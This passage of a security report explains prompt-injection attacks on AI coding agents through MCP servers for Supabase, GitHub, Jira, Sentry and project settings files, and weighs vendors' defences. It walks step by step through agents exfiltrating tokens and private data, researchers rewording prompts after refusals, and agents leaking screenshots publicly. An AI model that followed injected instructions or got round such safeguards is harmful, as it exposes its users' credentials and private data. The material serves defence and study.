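In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, and someone might notice 100 strange tickets. The attacker could also be luckier or more skilled than this assumes. If the agent's database role has no access to the tokens, the database rejects every query for them, no matter how many times the attacker tries.

Supabase applies a stricter rule in its own dashboard, where people can run SQL on their databases. *Safe SQL execution*, Supabase's instructions for coding agents that work on the dashboard, lets users run any statement they have provably written themselves. It forbids the dashboard from running statements that an attacker can influence, for example through a web address. The query that read the token table in the demonstration would fail this test, because a stranger's ticket influenced the agent that wrote it.

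Critics of the warnings proposed splitting the work between two model contexts, one that reads the tickets but has no access to the query tool, and another that can run queries but never sees the tickets. Ordinary program code checks the information and passes it between them. For ticket 102, the code might accept only a ticket number and a category, such as "syncing", from a fixed list. Ben's instructions then could not reach the context that runs queries.

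This works only if the code passes no free text to the context that runs queries. A written summary of the ticket can contain Ben's instructions, and free text in query results would let the attacker reach that context through the database. Cursor put everything in one context, so the developer in the demonstration couldn't have made this split by changing a setting. Supabase now suggests a design of this kind, called CaMeL, to companies that control the whole system, including the language model.

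### The server's current defaults

In September 2025, developers had to run the Supabase server themselves or use one run by another company. Supabase now hosts it remotely, and developers normally sign in through their browser. According to Supabase, the server works with the developer's own permissions, so signing in this way doesn't narrow what the agent can do. If a developer registers an OAuth application by hand, Supabase currently requires write access to every available scope.

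The main protections are still optional:

| Setting | Current default | Effect on the staged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Off | Would stop the agent from posting the tokens in the ticket |
| Project scoping | Off, so the agent can reach all projects | None, because both tables are in one project |
| Feature groups | All supported groups on, except storage | None, unless the developer switches off every group that can query the database |
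| Warnings around SQL results | On | Make the attack less likely to work |

Supabase describes read-only mode and project scoping as "recommended by default". In July 2025, Willison quoted documentation in which the sample configuration had both switched on, but the address for connecting an agent that the current setup page shows before the developer picks any options sets neither. A developer who copies that address gets a server that can read and write in every project of the organisation.

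Supabase's server now also asks the user to confirm destructive SQL before running it. This probably wouldn't have stopped the ticket attack, which only read one table and added a row to another. Supabase says that queries not classified as destructive run without confirmation, and that the check may miss some destructive ones. If the developer's client can't display the confirmation request, the query runs anyway.

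The server has stricter rules for notebooks, which are saved collections of queries. It requires confirmation before running any notebook query that does more than read data, and won't run the query if the client can't display the confirmation request. A similar rule for `execute_sql` would have given the developer a chance to stop the tokens from being posted. It would also interrupt developers whenever an agent made a routine change, which may be why Supabase limited the SQL confirmation to destructive queries. Some clients can answer confirmation requests automatically, so Supabase does not treat a confirmation as proof that a person approved the action.

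Supabase has relaxed its advice on live data. In May 2026, it still told developers not to connect the server to production and said it was designed only for development and testing. It now allows a production connection when the task requires it, as long as the developer limits the server to one project, turns on read-only mode, restricts the feature groups and requests as little data as possible. It also says that agents monitoring a database with nobody present to approve their actions should have only read-only tools and should recommend changes instead of making them.

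The new advice is more realistic, because developers sometimes have to investigate problems that occur only with live data. But it depends on settings that are off by default. The security section of the same documentation gives an example in which a customer's ticket contains instructions for Cursor to copy a sensitive table into a reply. A developer who connects the server to a live support desk and keeps the defaults still gives the agent everything it would need to do that.

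## Issues and tickets that reach other company systems: GitHub and Jira

In the Supabase demonstration, the customer's ticket and the stolen tokens were in the same database. An attack path can also cross from one system into another, or from the public part of a system into the private part. Security firms demonstrated three such paths between May and August 2025, one on GitHub and two on Jira, Atlassian's ticketing system. All three firms sell defences against this kind of attack, and none reported a real victim.

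### A public issue that opens private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Only people with the owner's permission can read a private one. Many developers keep both kinds under one account.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an agent can carry data from the private kind to the public kind. The test user had a public repository with a Pacman game, several private repositories, and the chat application Claude Desktop connected to GitHub's official MCP server. The attack went as follows:

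1. The attacker opens an issue on the Pacman repository. It contains instructions for an agent, presented as a suggestion to say more about the project's author.
2. The user asks Claude to look at the open issues.
3. The server returns the issues, and the attacker's text enters the prompt.
4. The model follows the instructions and reads files in the user's private repositories.
5. It puts what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, on the Pacman repository. Anyone can read it there.

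The pull request exposed the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America, all invented for the test. The test used Claude 4 Opus, then a new model. Invariant Labs did not measure how often the attack worked, and newer models may resist it better. Claude Desktop is not a coding agent, but any agent connected to the same server with the same access can take the same steps.

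As in the Supabase case, permanent approval defeats the confirmation prompts that Claude Desktop shows by default. Invariant Labs says many users choose permanent approval. A list of permitted tools wouldn't have helped either, because the user had approved every tool in the attack, as Arora points out in *Exfil through an approved tool*. Reading an issue, reading a file and opening a pull request are ordinary steps in programming work.

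### The server, the token and the agent

The GitHub server's code has no flaw, as Invariant Labs itself says, although it wrongly introduces its finding as a critical vulnerability in the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack used no bug, and that the server could reach the private data because it acts through the user's account. The server returned the issues, read the files and opened the pull request in response to valid requests.

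The private files were reachable because the same GitHub token gave access to both public and private repositories, as Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* points out. If the token had covered only the Pacman repository, GitHub would have refused the request in step 4, whatever the model had read.

The remaining fault was that the agent followed instructions in a stranger's issue and published private text its user had never asked it to publish.

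### A customer's email that reaches a developer's laptop

Many companies answer customers through Zendesk, a support service, and automatically copy incoming messages into Jira as tickets. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* points out that anyone who can email the support address can therefore get text to a developer's agent. Zenity Labs tested such a ticket on Cursor with a Jira MCP server connected.

The first ticket told Cursor to find API keys in the project, and Cursor refused. The researcher then described the same secrets in harmless words. With auto-run on, which lets Cursor act without asking, Cursor found a login token in the repository and sent it out. The researcher got the token out in two ways, through a comment on the Jira ticket and through a web request to an address the attacker controls. If the company copies Jira comments back to Zendesk, the customer could receive the secret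 as a reply from support.

The other test targeted files outside the project folder. The researcher put dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in the home directory. Cursor refused several tickets that tried to get at them, then accepted one with encoded instructions that looked like debugging details. The External-File Protection setting was on, but it doesn't stop Cursor from reading files outside the project. Cursor found the credentials and prepared to send them. It stopped there because the researcher had switched off auto-run as a precaution, so the test doesn't demonstrate a completed theft.

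Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, although the developer still has to ask Cursor for help with the ticket. The Zenity researcher could see each refusal and reword the next ticket. An outsider who only sends emails would not see why an attempt had failed, but could test the attack on a copy of Cursor first.

### A service-desk ticket that returns internal data

In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the network security company Cato Networks demonstrate an attack that needs no access to a laptop. They used Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product, where customers file tickets through a portal. Atlassian had released a remote MCP server the month before.

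In the demonstration, an outsider files a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer processes it with Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The model follows the instructions, collects internal data that the engineer can see, and writes it into the same ticket, where the outsider reads it without ever connecting to the server.

Waizel and colleagues also describe an attack that they did not carry out. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a request that leads an agent to add a comment to every open Jira issue. The comment links to a fake internal page, and an employee who opens it gets malware. The researchers also found many companies' service portals through a Google search, but the search can't show how many of those companies let an agent process the tickets.

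The three demonstrations compare as follows:

| | Invariant Labs | Zenity Labs | Waizel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write the text | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone who could email the support address | A customer using the service portal |
| Whose access the agent used | The repository owner's | The developer's, in Jira and on the laptop | The support engineer's |
| What the agent reached | Private repositories | A login token in the project and dummy AWS credentials outside it | Internal Jira data |
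| Where the data went | A public pull request | A ticket comment or a web request; the AWS credentials stayed on the laptop | The outsider's own ticket |

### Why access rules that are correct separately can fail together

Every system in these demonstrations enforced its own access rules. GitHub let an owner read private files, and Jira let a support engineer write in a customer's ticket. Like Supabase's row-level security, these checks don't track where the text in a comment or pull request came from.

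Even before agents, a support engineer could copy an internal note into a customer's ticket, and companies relied on the engineer not to. They also let strangers file tickets, because a ticket could do little harm when only people read it. Once an agent reads tickets with the engineer's access, anyone who can file a ticket has some influence over everything the engineer can do.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a rule that would cover the gap. Every piece of data carries a list of the people who may read it. If an agent writes something based on several pieces, only people on all of their lists may receive it. In symbols, with R₁ to Rₙ as the lists,

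permitted readers = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Suppose the engineer and a manager may read an internal note, while the engineer and a customer may read the customer's ticket. Only the engineer may read both, so only the engineer may read a reply that draws on both ({engineer, manager} ∩ {engineer, customer} = {engineer}). Posting the reply in the ticket would show it to the customer, so the agent should not post it on its own. Jira would still allow the post, because it checks only whether the engineer may write in the ticket.

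Within Jira, Atlassian could in principle apply such a rule itself, since it holds both lists. It can't do so for Zenity Labs' path, because Jira has no record of who may read a file on a developer's laptop. The laptop can't apply the rule either, since it has no record of who will see a Jira comment. Only the harness handles both the file and the comment, so it would have to carry the lists from one system to the other.

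In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Willison discusses Cato's report alongside Atlassian's promise that its server keeps data secure and within permissions. The agent in Cato's report did stay within the engineer's permissions.

### How the vendors responded

Cursor answered Zenity Labs in three days, calling the problem a "known issue" and advising users to connect only MCP servers that access trusted content. This advice is hard to follow with Jira, because a company can trust the product and still receive strangers' text through it. Cursor also recommended protecting secrets stored in a repository with `.cursorignore`, a file that lists what the agent should not read. But the AWS credentials were outside the repository, and Zenity Labs regards `.cursorignore` as a best-effort measure.

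In an undated note to customers that doesn't mention Cato's report, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients with its products "a customer-elected action". Atlassian recommends giving the agent as little access as possible, requiring a person's approval before any change to data, and keeping logs. An approval step could have stopped the theft from the service desk if the engineer had read the reply before it went out. Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking or flagging remote tool calls that create or edit anything, and their company's product can do this. Blocking all such calls would also stop the agent from answering tickets.

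Arora, who offers a defence tool, found no public reply from GitHub to Invariant Labs. A user later reproduced the attack in a report, which went stale without an official answer. But GitHub has since added several restrictions to its server.

### Tokens limited to chosen repositories

A GitHub user can create two kinds of personal access token for a program. The older kind, classic tokens, has a `repo` scope, which the software vendor Portkey's documentation describes as full control of private repositories. The newer kind, fine-grained tokens, lets the user select repositories and permissions, so a token could cover only the Pacman repository.

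However, broad tokens are more convenient. In its June 2026 instructions for the server, GitHub (2026) lists `repo` as the required scope for many tools, including those that only read the results of automated jobs. It also advises users to grant minimal permissions and keep a separate token for each project. A developer who follows this advice has to create and renew several tokens and switch between them when changing projects.

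As with Supabase, signing in to GitHub's remote server through OAuth doesn't necessarily narrow access. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, written for the UK government, says GitHub rotates OAuth tokens automatically but warns that users tend to grant more scope than they need. In January, the server began hiding tools that the token has no permission to use, according to GitHub (2026). Hiding tools wouldn't separate public from private repositories for a user whose token can read files in both.

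For users who keep a broad token, Invariant Labs instead proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. Its own product, Guardrails, can enforce this by comparing the repository named in each tool call with those named earlier. In the demonstration, the agent would have read the Pacman issues and then been blocked from opening any private repository. The rule also prevents a developer from using the agent to change both a public library and the private application that uses it in one session.

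Limiting the agent to one repository still leaves some private data within reach, because even a public repository can contain private data. GitHub's definitions on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, mark unpublished security advisories, draft releases and secret-scanning alerts as private even in a public repository. The alerts can include the leaked secret. If the token permits it, an agent could copy any of these into a public issue in the same repository. A narrow token for the MCP server also doesn't restrict an agent that can run shell commands with the developer's own GitHub login.

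### What GitHub's server filters

The first restriction was on what the agent sends. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls to public repositories for secrets such as keys and tokens, and said this would help protect against prompt injection. The scan is on by default, but a user can usually override a block. It would not have stopped the Pacman pull request, because a salary doesn't have the format of a key or token.

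Other restrictions limit what the agent reads. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server strips hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests by default. Microsoft (2026) observed real injection attempts in public repositories, including one inside an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but a model can read. Stripping hidden text would not have removed the instructions in Invariant Labs' issue, which were visible.

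The same release introduced lockdown mode, which would have blocked the issue. In a public repository, it shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the code. Users have to switch it on, and it has no effect on private repositories. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested it in August on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The mode blocked an outsider's issue, but also one whose author the tester believed could change the code. The server refused both because the tester's token lacked permission to check anyone's rights. Lockdown mode therefore suits maintainers working on their own projects. However, GitHub lists sorting issues from the public among the reasons to turn it off, so even these maintainers may have to work without it when they most need protection.

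The newest restriction follows Microsoft's approach. On request, GitHub's server labels each result as public or private and as trusted or untrusted. In Invariant Labs' case, the issue would make the agent's context untrusted, and the files would make it private. A rule in the harness would then prevent the agent from posting publicly. GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, can enforce this rule, but the feature is experimental and covers only some GitHub tools and no other MCP servers.

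The labels also depend on a decision about whom to trust. The definitions on pkg.go.dev treat all issue text as untrusted, whereas Microsoft says the server labels issues from private repositories as trusted. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says that GitHub's automated agent workflows likewise treat all items in private repositories as approved. If a company copies customers' emails into a private repository's issues, as many companies do with Jira issues, an outsider's text would be trusted as if a colleague had written it.

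The public-to-private path reappeared in July 2026 in an attack on those workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes how Noma Security, another vendor, demonstrated it on its own repositories. The workflow started when an issue was assigned, and it could read other repositories in the organisation. An outsider's issue led the agent to post the contents of a private file as a public comment. GitHub's safeguards blocked the request until Levi reworded it. Levi calls this a vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more weight on the workflow's excessive permissions, which went against GitHub's guidance. Narrower read access would have stopped the leak. GitHub Next acknowledges that its filter can't yet prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracks private data but doesn't block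 its release.

Agents have also moved private data into public repositories with no attacker involved. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that the research group Glow Labs found at more than 300 organisations. Developers had asked agents to prove that a change to a user interface worked. The agents couldn't attach screenshots to a pull request from the command line, so some posted the images publicly. The images included customer billing records, and in 93% of cases they were in repositories under employees' own usernames. Hiding strangers' text from the agent would not have prevented this, and neither would a rule that applies only when an agent handles both untrusted and private data. The harness would have to stop private data from going public even when every instruction came from the developer.

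## A false error report that runs commands on a developer's machine: Sentry

In June 2026, the company Tenet Security sent false reports to Sentry, a service that collects error reports, and got coding agents to run a command on developers' machines. Tenet calls this "agentjacking". An outsider needs an account or has to write to a support desk to reach an agent through GitHub or Jira, but can send an error report without doing either.

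Unlike the staged attacks on Supabase, GitHub and Jira, this test reached agents at real companies. The code that ran there was harmless. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it had a commercial interest in the result. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's launch on 17 June, days after the research appeared.

### A key that anyone can use

When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the page's code sends a report to Sentry. The report includes a key called a DSN (Data Source Name), which identifies the Sentry project the report belongs to. Any visitor can find the key by looking at the page's code. Sentry documents this as safe because the key lets its holder submit errors but not read anything in the project.

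That design was reasonable while only people read the reports, because someone who filled the error log with nonsense could do little more than waste a developer's time. Tech Jacks Solutions explains that the design treats write access to the log as harmless because the entries are only observations. Cloudflare and Datadog use the same kind of public key, according to TechSpective (2026).

Replacing the exposed key doesn't stop an attacker, who can read the new one on the same page because the website has to publish it too. Tech Jacks Solutions recommends replacing it, which is the usual remedy for an exposed key.

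### From a log entry to a command

The accounts in The Hacker News (2026) and the blog post *Agentjacking* (2026) describe the attack as follows:

1. The attacker copies the key from a company's website and sends Sentry a false error. The attacker controls almost everything in it, including the error message and the list of function calls that supposedly led to the failure.
2. Part of the text imitates a section headed "Resolution", which presents a command as a diagnostic step.
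3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
4. The agent requests the issues through Sentry's MCP server, and the false error enters the prompt.
5. The model takes the attacker's text for repair advice and requests the command. The harness runs it under the developer's account.
6. The command downloads a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript software, and runs it.

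The disguise in step 2 works because Sentry's server returns each error as a document in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and code blocks. Tenet put its own Markdown in the error message and the names of other fields, so the fake section looked just like the parts from Sentry's template. SQL injection exploits the same mistake of failing to separate outside data from trusted text.

This attack needed two tools, whereas the Supabase demonstration needed only one. Sentry's server gave the agent a stranger's error report, and the agent's shell ran the commands in it. The shell had no access to such reports until the server supplied them. A security review of the Sentry connection alone would conclude that it lets the agent read a log, and would miss that the agent could then run commands from that log.

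The package runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the environment variables and the cloud keys and Git credentials in the home directory. An attacker who could only add entries to a log can therefore read all of these. The keys also give access to other systems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* lists private source code, cloud infrastructure and the automated pipelines that build and release software.

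The attacker also needs much less from the model than in the earlier cases. The Supabase theft took several correct queries, and Cursor refused Zenity Labs' first ticket because the request for API keys was explicit. In Tenet's attack, the model only has to run what looks like a diagnostic tool once. The package's own code then does the searching and sending, so those steps don't depend on the model's cooperation.

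### Exposure, execution and theft

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that 2,388 organisations were exposed and more than 100 agents acted on false error reports, but neither figure is a count of thefts.

| | Tenet's finding | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2,388 organisations with usable keys | A stranger could send them false errors |
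| Execution | More than 100 agents | The agents read a false error and ran Tenet's package |
| Theft | None reported in the June tests | A malicious package could have taken the secrets it found |

Tenet found the keys by searching websites' code, public source code and indexes of the internet. An organisation counts as exposed whether or not it uses coding agents. The attack works only if a developer there has also connected an agent to Sentry, asked it to look at the errors and let it run commands.

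The second figure counts agents, although Hackread's *Agentjacking* and TechSpective both report it as more than 100 organisations. The number of organisations may be lower if several agents belonged to one company. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, a single false error took over all the coding agents of the largest company tested, which was worth about $250 billion.

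According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code From*, the package examined the environment variables, checked the sizes of configuration files such as the one for Amazon's cloud service, and looked at the network connections. It then sent a summary to Tenet's server. This shows that the secrets were within reach. The reference in Tenet's post to keys "silently exfiltrated" to an attacker's server describes what a malicious package could do.

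According to SecurityWeek, an attack in Tenet's August follow-up got Claude Code to send out environment secrets and cloud credentials.

### What the 85% measures

Tenet also reported a success rate of 85%, but press accounts differ on what it is a percentage of. The Hacker News describes it as the rate "against injected errors" in tests on over 100 organisations. The blog post *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) calls it a share of attack attempts, while Infosecurity Magazine links it to "over 100 real-world targets". Most accounts apply the figure to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together, but *Agentjacking* applies it to Claude Code alone.

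The summary that opens Tenet's post gives no success rate, and none of the press accounts gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent. Some of the confusion about the rate may come from changes to the post. Tenet dated it 9 June but kept testing until 17 June, according to Hackread, and Aviatrix lists it under a different title.

Simple arithmetic rules out some readings. The 85% can't be a share of the exposed organisations, since that would mean about 2,030 successes. It can't be a share of exactly 100 targets either, because 85 successes would be fewer than the 100 or more agents that acted. If both figures describe the same tests, Tenet must have made at least

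100 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 118 attempts.

They may well describe different tests. When an agent at another company ran the package, the package reported back to Tenet. Agents that refused or never read the error sent nothing, so Tenet could count successes but couldn't calculate a success rate without knowing the number of failures. The 85% probably comes from agents that Tenet could watch directly or from companies that told it what happened.

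The most plausible reading is that 85% of the agents that read a false error in these tests ran the command. For an attacker who sends false errors to strangers, the success rate would be much lower. Suppose that at one in 50 of the exposed organisations, an agent reads the error and is allowed to run commands. The attacker would then succeed at

2,388 × 0.02 × 0.85 ≈ 41 organisations.

The one-in-50 figure is invented, and nobody has published the real one. But the attacker can send the same false error to every organisation on the list with almost no effort, so even a low rate could produce many victims.

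All these figures come from Tenet, and there is no independent replication in any of the accounts. NVIDIA separately demonstrated that untrusted data can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on developers' machines, which supports the mechanism but not Tenet's 85% figure.

These accounts include no confirmed use by attackers either. CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether anyone has used the technique outside tests. A second article from Tech Jacks Solutions describes an "active exploit campaign", but it is based only on Tenet's research, so the campaign appears to be Tenet's own testing.

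### Why monitoring saw only authorised actions

Tenet says the attack gets past every common security product because each step is authorised. It calls this the "Authorized Intent Chain". The products it names look for different things:

| Product | What it checks | What the attack looks like to it |
|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Requests to the company's own website | Nothing, because the false error goes straight to Sentry |
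| Access management | Whether an account has the right to do something | A developer's account acting within its rights |
| Endpoint monitoring | Suspicious programs and behaviour on the laptop | A coding agent installing and running a package |
| Network firewall or VPN | Connections into and out of the company's network | A download from a well-known registry, then a web request |

Coding agents download packages and run diagnostic tools all day, so people would soon ignore an alarm that sounded each time. To recognise this attack, a monitor would need evidence that the suggestion to run this particular package came from a stranger's error report. That evidence is in the agent's prompt, which none of these products reads.

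Still, Tenet's tests can't fully support its claim that the attack is "invisible to every security control." According to HEAL Security, the package sent only a small summary, under a header that identified it as a security scan, so allowing it through may have been correct. A malicious package would have to read the credentials themselves and send them to an unfamiliar address, which would give endpoint and network monitoring more activity to detect. The accounts also omit which security products were running on the affected machines and how strictly they were configured.

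The attack shows that a company can't rely on a rule against unauthorised behaviour. Someone first has to decide whether an agent that reads public error reports should be authorised to run unknown packages. Tenet concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is in the running agent. Its reasoning is sound for the four products above, but Tenet sells protection for agents, so the conclusion also suits its business.

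### Telling the agent to ignore untrusted data

Tenet tried to prevent the attack by warning agents, in detailed system prompts and in skills, not to trust what their tools return. Agents ran the command anyway. According to Callahan, Tenet concluded that a better prompt cannot fix the problem.

Tenet's co-founder Barak Sternberg told TechSpective that an agent investigating an error treats the fix as the result of its own investigation rather than as outside data, so it doesn't apply the instruction to distrust outside data. This is a guess about what happens inside the model, and the accounts describe no experiment that tests it.

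The instruction also has a more basic problem, which is that everything in an error report comes from outside, including the message and function calls that the agent needs to find the fault. An agent that ignored all of it could not do what the developer asked. The agent would instead have to use the report as evidence while ignoring any advice in it, even though the advice seems to come from Sentry, the service the developer told it to consult.

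The model could at least follow a narrower instruction, such as never to run a command found in an error report, but it might not do so every time. The accounts don't compare success rates with and without warnings, so the warnings may have prevented some attacks. CPO Magazine writes that the agents would "always execute" the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of 85%. It also reports that sandboxing did not stop agents from acting on the false errors, but that doesn't show what the commands could reach from inside the sandbox.

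Refusals can help an attacker. In the August follow-up, Tenet had one AI session write attacks against another. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that each refusal revealed the wording the target would accept, until the attack worked. Both sessions ran in Tenet's lab, whereas an outsider who sends errors to Sentry would have to test attacks on a copy of the product first, as with Cursor and the Jira tickets.

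### Who should fix it

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It switched on a filter that blocks one specific piece of text from Tenet's tests, but an attacker can get around it by changing the wording. All of this comes from Tenet. *Agentjacking* noted in mid-June that Sentry had published no statement of its own.

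Sentry says that it can't tell false errors from real ones when they arrive, and that the makers of models and agents have to deal with the problem. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, calls this position "architecturally honest". Sentry has to accept whatever text a failing program produces, and real error messages often contain code and suggested commands. A filter strict enough to stop every attack would also discard reports that developers need.

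But Sentry runs both the MCP server and the service that receives errors, so it can distinguish text submitted with a public key from text in its own template, even if it can't recognise a false error. The server could label each kind of text, or neutralise the Markdown in submitted text so that it can't imitate a Sentry heading. Injected advice would then no longer look like Sentry's, though the model might still follow it.

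In its post, Tenet blames the models, which can't tell data from instructions. Model makers can make their models more resistant, but Sternberg doubts that they can solve the problem alone. Telling a legitimate new package from a malicious one often requires knowledge of the particular business, which a company like Anthropic doesn't have. Once an error leaves the server, Sentry can't see what an agent does with it.

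The harness handles both the incoming error and the outgoing command, so it can require approval for any command that follows from an outside source, without judging whether the advice is honest. Tenet's free settings for Cursor and Claude Code, called agent-jackstop, are meant to work this way. Forkast notes that they cover only those two agents and reduce the damage without eliminating prompt injection. It also reports that the problem has no CVE (the public catalogue number companies use to track a software flaw) because no single product contains a bug to patch.

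Sternberg compares the situation to the early days of cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to agree on who had to secure what. No such agreement exists for agents. The case for making the harness responsible for blocking the command is strong, because only the harness can stop it regardless of the model's output. But the harness can apply a rule about outside text only if that text is marked as coming from outside, and for errors, Sentry is the one that can mark it.

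Sentry had more responsibility in the August follow-up because it involved Seer, the company's own AI agent for analysing errors. According to SecurityWeek, Seer read a crafted report and proposed the fake fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. A warning label on the original report would not have been enough, because the advice came from Sentry's product. Seer would have had to pass on the warning that its proposal was based on a stranger's text.

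## Project files that start programs or instruct the agent

A coding agent can encounter text written by strangers even without a connection to Sentry or Jira, because developers often download other people's projects. A project's settings can name a program that the harness starts without any decision by the model. Its documentation can also contain instructions that the model reads and follows. Even a model that resisted every malicious instruction couldn't stop a program that starts before the model has read anything.

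### What a developer approves by trusting a folder

Workspace trust is the user's one-time approval of a project folder. After that, the harness acts on the settings in the folder. These can include a shared list of the team's MCP servers, so that every colleague gets the same tools. Claude Code reads this list from `.mcp.json`, which gives each local server's name and the command that starts it, and that command can run any program.

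In May 2026, Utevsky, in *TrustFall*, tested what trusting a folder sets off in four command-line agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Utevsky works for Adversa AI, which sells AI security. All four started the project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. In Claude Code, the demonstrated attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a repository with two settings files. One defines an MCP server under an ordinary name, such as that of a code formatter, and the other approves the server in advance.
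2. A developer downloads the repository and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. The trust dialog appears with "yes" preselected, and the developer presses Enter.
4. The harness reads both files and starts the server outside any sandbox.
5. The program can now read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects, and send them out. The developer sees only the usual Claude Code prompt.

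The attack needs no injected text or tool call because the harness follows its settings. It doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so there is no success rate to report. Utevsky's harmless version opens the calculator app.

The agents differ in how much they tell the user beforehand:

| Agent | Trust dialog mentions MCP servers | Trust dialog lists each server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
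| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust dialog was more detailed. It warned that the project's MCP file could execute code, and it offered a middle option of trusting the folder with MCP switched off. Version 2.1.129, which Utevsky tested, asks whether the user created or trusts the project. It says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but a local MCP server isn't confined to that folder.

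Claude Code is stricter when a project tries to switch off the permission prompts. It shows a separate red warning whose default answer is to exit. Utevsky argues that approving MCP servers is more dangerous, because the attacker's program runs without the model doing anything. Anthropic declined the report, replying that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them.

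Anthropic had already patched three related flaws, according to Utevsky. In October 2025 it stopped project servers from starting before the trust dialog appeared. In January 2026 it patched a project setting that redirected the agent's traffic to an attacker, and in March it patched another that skipped the dialog. Each patch covered one setting, and Utevsky wants Anthropic to review the practice of accepting such settings from a project.

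Codex was not among the four agents, but Datadog Security Labs found that its project-level MCP settings also start a program once the user trusts the folder. In Claude Code, Datadog used a project setting to change where the system looks for programs, so Claude Code's automatic Git check ran a program from the repository instead of the real Git. In both cases, the program ran before the user typed a first request.

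A project's Git settings can also start programs. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), Manifold Security found eight flaws in seven agents that made them run commands from a project's Git configuration outside their sandboxes. The project has to arrive with its hidden Git folder intact, as in a shared archive, because an ordinary download through Git doesn't copy those settings. Four of the eight flaws had no fix when Manifold published them in September.

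Attackers already use project settings to target people who open a folder in an ordinary editor. Google Cloud describes a VS Code settings file that downloads and runs code while hiding how it does so. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security firm, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google's threat intelligence service linked it to a known group.

### Approval that outlasts the approved command

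A careful developer might read a project's MCP file, find nothing wrong and approve the server. In August 2026, the researcher Kev Breen reported that this approval can remain in effect after the approved command changes.

A researcher who publishes as felixbillieres had earlier described the same flaw in Claude Code 2.1.63. Claude Code shows the user the server's full configuration for approval, but it stores only the server's name and checks only that name in later sessions. An attacker who gets a change into the project, for instance through a pull request, can keep the name and replace the command. The next time a developer who has the change starts Claude Code, the new command runs without another approval prompt.

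Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how trust persists in the same way in Codex and Gemini CLI. Mindgard is a security vendor too, but the mechanism is a long-known kind of mistake, in which a program checks one thing and later uses another.

The harness could store a fingerprint of the whole configuration and ask again whenever the configuration changes. Developers would get a new prompt after every legitimate update and might stop reading the prompts. The fingerprint also wouldn't change if an attacker left the command alone and edited the script it runs. To detect that edit, the harness would also have to fingerprint the script and everything it loads.

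### The same file in an automated build

Many projects test each proposed change automatically on a build server. Anthropic's Claude Code Action lets Claude Code work on pull requests and issues there. No trust dialog appears, because no developer is present to answer it.

NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in versions of the action before 1.0.74. An outsider could open a pull request containing a malicious `.mcp.json`. When a privileged user or an automatic trigger called Claude on that pull request, the action fetched the outsider's version of the project, read the file and enabled every server in it. The attacker's program then ran on the build server, where it could read the keys and tokens available to the job. A build job was also part of the attack path in the real breach at Cline, which makes a coding agent.

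Utevsky had demonstrated this variant on an Adversa test repository. Seconds after the job began, it sent all its environment variables, including a secret the researchers had planted, to a collection address.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.74. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-47751*, the action now restores the settings from the project's base branch before Claude starts. The base branch is the version the pull request proposes to change, so an outsider's settings have no effect until a maintainer accepts them. However, Claude still reads the outsider's code and text.

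OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity of 5.3 out of 10. The score reflects low harm to the action itself but high harm to other systems, which fits an attack that mainly steals keys. Glexia's copy of the record includes a July assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation.

Utevsky advises teams to pin the action to one version so that a tampered update can't reach them. If that version has a vulnerability, they stay on it until someone changes the setting.

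### A repository with no malicious code in it

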